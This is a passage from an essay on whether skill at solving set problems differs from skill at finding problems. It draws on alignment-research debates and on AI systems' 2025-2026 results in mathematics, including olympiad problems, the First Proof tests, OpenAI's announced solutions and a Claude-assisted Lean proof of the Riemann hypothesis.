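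Others defended the Bobs, arguing that research that looks shallow may turn out to be the beginning of the answer. When neural networks began to produce fluent text, many language specialists dismissed it as a surface trick that made no progress on true understanding, and some of the papers that now look most important got little attention when they appeared. Wentworth agreed that interpretability could follow this pattern. He thought it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. Nanda's work on a small network is interpretability research, and critics could easily describe it as a clean problem chosen because it was easy to study.

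Another reply accepted much of the diagnosis but not the emphasis on technical skill. It listed the qualities that a preparadigmatic field needs, including the ability to form new concepts and, above all, a willingness to stay confused. Einstein, for example, took about ten years to get from his first inkling of special relativity to the finished theory. One reader found this view appealing but was also suspicious of it, having seen no promising work in this style from people who weren't visibly very clever. Neither the reply nor the reader gave any figures.

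Wentworth's proposal could be tested by seeing whether physics postdocs make progress on the core problems or only stay stuck on them for longer. One commenter asked whether anybody had done this. Wentworth had only his impressions from one conference, and an organiser of that conference was uneasy about his using it to dismiss everyone else's work.

A doctoral student in physics who had followed alignment research for years asked how to start contributing. The student's only lead was to apply to MATS, which seemed likely to lead to working on easy problems. Some people replied that the programme would quickly teach the student about the whole field and provide people to argue with. Another warned that it would use up energy the student could have spent thinking about the problem from scratch.

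## What AI systems that win contests show

Medallists usually differ from other people in several ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of contest skill. AI systems offer a useful comparison because developers have trained them heavily on problems with checkable answers, and the best now match top contestants. If solving problems and finding them are separate abilities, these systems could well have acquired only the first.

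### From set problems to famous ones

Since the summer of 2025, AI systems have gone from olympiad problems to some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. In every case below, a person had already stated the question.

| Date | Result | Who stated the question |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Five of the six IMO problems | The contest's organisers |
| February 2026 | More than half of ten research questions | Mathematicians who already had proofs |
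| May 2026 | A counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture | Paul Erdős |
| June 2026 | Seven of ten further research questions | Mathematicians who already had proofs |
| October 2026 | 372 long-standing problems, by OpenAI's count | Other mathematicians; OpenAI chose about 4,000 to try |
| November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 |

AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, and a companion system for geometry had already solved four of the six problems from the 2024 IMO. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was not very impressed by how they did it. AlphaProof solved the last problem, which almost no contestant did, by applying the given condition repeatedly until it had a long, tedious case-by-case proof. People solve that problem by working out general properties of the function it describes. The two problems AlphaProof missed were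 in combinatorics, and neither seemed solvable by this kind of repetitive work.

Epoch AI gave language models a 5 percent chance of solving one of the two hardest problems in 2025 or finding a creative solution. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that several models then solved five of the six problems, so each must have solved at least one of the hardest two.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set a test closer to research. In February, they published ten questions that had come up in their own work and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week. One question is whether every network of points and links contains a fairly large group of points whose links to one another make up, in a precise sense, only a small part of the whole.

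Abouzaid and colleagues divide research into choosing questions, developing theories for approaching them, and proving the answers. First Proof tests only the last of these. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman could prove it only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way of describing how they change.

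The models solved over half of the questions, with varying amounts of human help. OpenAI writes that its staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked fruitful, and that for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. These are small judgements, but they make it harder to tell what the model could do alone.

The second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was stricter. The researchers ran four systems themselves, allowed no human input, and had about thirty mathematicians referee the results without knowing which system had written what. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer passed. This score probably understates how well the systems could do on typical questions of this length, because several leading models had already failed on all ten in preliminary tests.

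The referees found that the solutions varied greatly. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem, and several of the solutions borrowed his phrasing without citing him. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on the problem in metric geometry. Many solutions explained the routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest step only briefly.

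That last fault recalls Yudkowsky's doubt that gifted outsiders would know where the real difficulties of alignment are. In The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who helped write a human version of the unit-distance result, finds the same fault in the best models. A system can evidently get through the hard part of an argument without being able to identify it for a reader.

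The unit-distance problem is to find how many pairs, among a given number of points on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. According to Human Progress, which reposted OpenAI's account, the company found the counterexample while evaluating an unreleased model on open research problems. Around the start of August, OpenAI published ten more results on problems where, it said, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent under $2,000 on each but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

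OpenAI's October release was far larger. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company tried about 4,000 problems and solved 372, roughly one in eleven. OpenAI published no data on the failures, and only 127 of the solutions came with code that lets a computer check the logic. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that most of the solutions came from a single prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

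The Riemann hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the communities that use and maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

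The table is good evidence that AI has improved very quickly at solving problems. Its right-hand column is poor evidence about whether AI can find them, because people designed the tests to measure only solving. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its collection of open problems contains only questions that working mathematicians proposed and whose solutions a computer can verify. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues said they had no concrete proposal for an experiment that would measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

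### Questions nobody had asked

A few cases come closer to testing problem-finding. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians was studying the possible arrangements of a deck of cards. They wanted pairs of arrangements for which the set of arrangements between them had the largest possible d-invariant, a measure of the set's complexity. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and refines them over many rounds.

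AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced a program of about 50 lines. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the group, realised that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. When the mathematicians worked out why, they found that the arrangements in between formed an enormous cube in many dimensions. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine. Another member said the structure had been in front of mathematicians for 50 years.

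In Getzels's terms this was a discovered problem, but it is hard to say who discovered it. The system was maximising a quantity that people had chosen, and nothing in its task rewarded finding a surprising pattern. People saw that the pattern was worth explaining, but they would probably not have looked there without the program.

One of the August results followed a similar course. OpenAI's model constructed a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that finite ones cannot approximate, which filled the gap between two earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. Kun and Thom soon published a simpler paper that built on the result. Thom told The Washington Post that the model's problem-solving was very clever, but that the new concepts had again come from people engaging with the proof.

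Asking a model directly for something interesting worked badly, at least early this year. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that a model asked to search algebraic geometry for new examples of some phenomenon would fail basically every time. Litt thinks much of mathematics advances because somebody notices an odd example and draws consequences from it, and some of his own favourite projects began that way. But in the same interview he said the open problems AI could solve were about as hard as an easy or middling IMO question. That estimate was out of date within months, and the failure rate may be too.

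Alpöge's proof is an intermediate case. The question was already 167 years old, but someone still had to decide how to approach it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he directed the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts this with OpenAI's October results, nearly all of which came from a simple prompt. One exception was a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

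It is still unclear whether these proofs contain new concepts. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's proof of the weaker result used many ideas people had toyed with but not managed to put together. At first glance, he found Alpöge's proof quite different. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean, as saying that nobody knows yet why the theorem is true. It will take people some time to work out what the code contains.

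Machines can produce new questions in bulk. Quanta Magazine mentions cases in which algorithms formulated a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with very little human involvement, and language models wrote the open problems in Levine's collection. Live Science's opinion article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out that an AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, all of them dead ends. Recognising the variation that matters is harder, and nobody has a good way to score that skill.

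### Tsimerman, Litt and Woit

The day after he received the Fields Medal, Tsimerman told a reporter that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do" (Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). He included theory-builders as well as problem-solvers like himself. Before his move to OpenAI, he had pointed out in an exchange with Litt that theory-builders also have to solve problems. If so, AI that solves problems easily will change their work too, even if no AI ever builds a theory.

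Litt also expects machines to overtake people, but he has been more cautious about when. Earlier this year he said he would be shocked if, within 20 years, AI were not producing mathematics better in many measurable ways than any person's. In August he gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at a meeting OpenAI held for about 40 mathematicians. In his worst case, AI produces so much advanced research that institutions see little reason to keep human experts, and the experts' knowledge disappears. He thinks this is unlikely but that mathematicians need to act to prevent it.

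In his interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that models lacked good ideas, and also that their main limitation was that they couldn't do tasks that take a person six months. The interviewer asked whether these were two different explanations, and Litt agreed that they were in tension. He said that a new technique is arguably a hundred old things put together, and that people have good ideas only after spending months on a problem. He wasn't sure whether time was the only thing needed.

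If the difference between finding and solving problems is mostly time, then they are not really separate abilities, and systems that can work for longer should get better at both. If finding problems also requires something else, systems could keep solving harder stated problems without ever proposing a good one. Later results don't settle this, because the systems were prompted to produce solutions.

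Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, drew a narrower conclusion from Tsimerman's announcement. He thought Tsimerman's was a very special case, and that AI would first disrupt the part of mathematics that consists of solving hard puzzles, because the systems are good at that. Woit has never cared for competitions and prefers the deep structures that connect mathematics with fundamental physics, an area where he had not yet seen AI do anything new and important. He also said he hadn't used the tools and knew of their abilities only second-hand.

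Woit wrote this in July, and much has happened since. One reader who agreed with him argued that AI's biggest results had been counterexamples, sharper bounds and better algorithms, which few mathematicians want to spend six months on. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit that description. But it still proves a conjecture somebody else stated, so Woit's distinction between solving puzzles and understanding deep structures could still hold. The mathematical physicist John Baez went further, replying to Woit that mathematics was never about solving puzzles that someone throws at you, and that if AI became better than people at understanding deep patterns, mathematics would have moved on rather than died.

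Predictions about what will remain for people have a poor record here. Earlier this year Tao compared AI models to jumping robots that could sometimes get up a six-foot wall but were nowhere near the Mount Everests of mathematics. He said only people could plan a route up the mountain. By November a model had helped solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics. Alpöge chose the approach, so Tao's claim about planning has held up better than his claim that models were nowhere near such problems.

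### What cheap solving does to the value of each skill

When something becomes easier to get, whatever it has to be combined with usually becomes more valuable. Several writers expect this to happen to choosing problems as AI gets better at solving them. The Live Science article argues that judgment about which questions matter will be scarce, and one expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* wants universities to give more weight to formulating problems and less to completing proofs. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that mathematics departments hire based on talks, discussion and oral examination, and stop treating papers as decisive evidence of ability.

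On this view, a medal should count for less than it did, because people can now buy access to AI systems with the skill it most directly certifies. It would still be evidence of persistence and general ability.

When solving problems takes less effort, one part of problem-finding, judging which problems are tractable, may become less valuable. A company that can try 4,000 problems and keep the 372 successful attempts needs this skill much less than a mathematician who can attempt only a few problems in a decade. Judging which problems are important would still matter.

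AI may also automate problem-finding. The best models in Mishra and colleagues' study could predict how interesting people would find a problem. That is far from choosing a research agenda, but it is a start on a scoring system, and developers have made fast progress wherever they had one.

AI's effect on training could also count against the optimists' view. Tao worries that AI discourages students from building their mental muscles by instantly solving many of the problems he sets. Joel David Hamkins, a mathematician at Notre Dame, has given up on homework and does everything in class. If people learn which problems are tractable by spending years on hard ones, students who let AI solve them may never acquire the judgement that is supposed to be becoming more valuable. Supervised contests would then be more useful as training, although their results would be less useful as credentials.

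These changes will probably affect some parts of alignment research more than others. A model's proof is easy to use only if it is also easy to check, and even in mathematics the checking can go wrong. OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University then found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

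Lean can check a theorem about power-seeking, but it can't settle Thorstad and Ngo's objection to the theorem's assumptions. So AI would probably help first with questions like ARC's estimation problem, where anybody can measure the answer, and much later with deciding what an honest answer about the diamond would be. Meanwhile, the field could fill up with correct results on the problems it can state precisely, and researchers would be more tempted to work only on those, as in Wentworth's streetlight comparison.

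### From machines back to people

If AI systems turned out to be very good at solving problems and very bad at finding them, that would be weak evidence about human medallists. AI systems are good at the tasks their developers could score. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the reinforcement learning that makes language models good at mathematics relies heavily on problems with short answers, because a computer can mark them. Nobody can mark a research question that way, so a gap between solving and finding in AI systems might come from what could be marked in training rather than from a deep difference between the two abilities.

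Human contestants, like AI systems, practise on problems that someone can mark. But a teenager who trains for the IMO also does many other things, such as choosing what to practise and talking about mathematics with friends, and has never had the rest of their thinking adjusted to raise a score.

Machines can also have one ability without others that go with it in people. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, says that language models make basic errors that virtually no trained person would make, yet also have subtle, original and correct ideas. AlphaProof earned the marks for an olympiad problem without the kind of insight the problem was meant to test. Models also seem to have read almost everything, as the discrete geometry problem in First Proof's second round shows. A person who solved that problem as quickly would probably have understood the earlier proof, and might have gone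 on to look for other uses for it.

The comparison is also weak because it rests on so few cases. Litt suggests thinking of each model as one mathematician with their own strengths and weaknesses. Early this year he counted three or four models that could solve mathematical problems reasonably well, and found that they tended to solve the same ones. That sample is too small, and its members too similar, to support general conclusions about contest winners.
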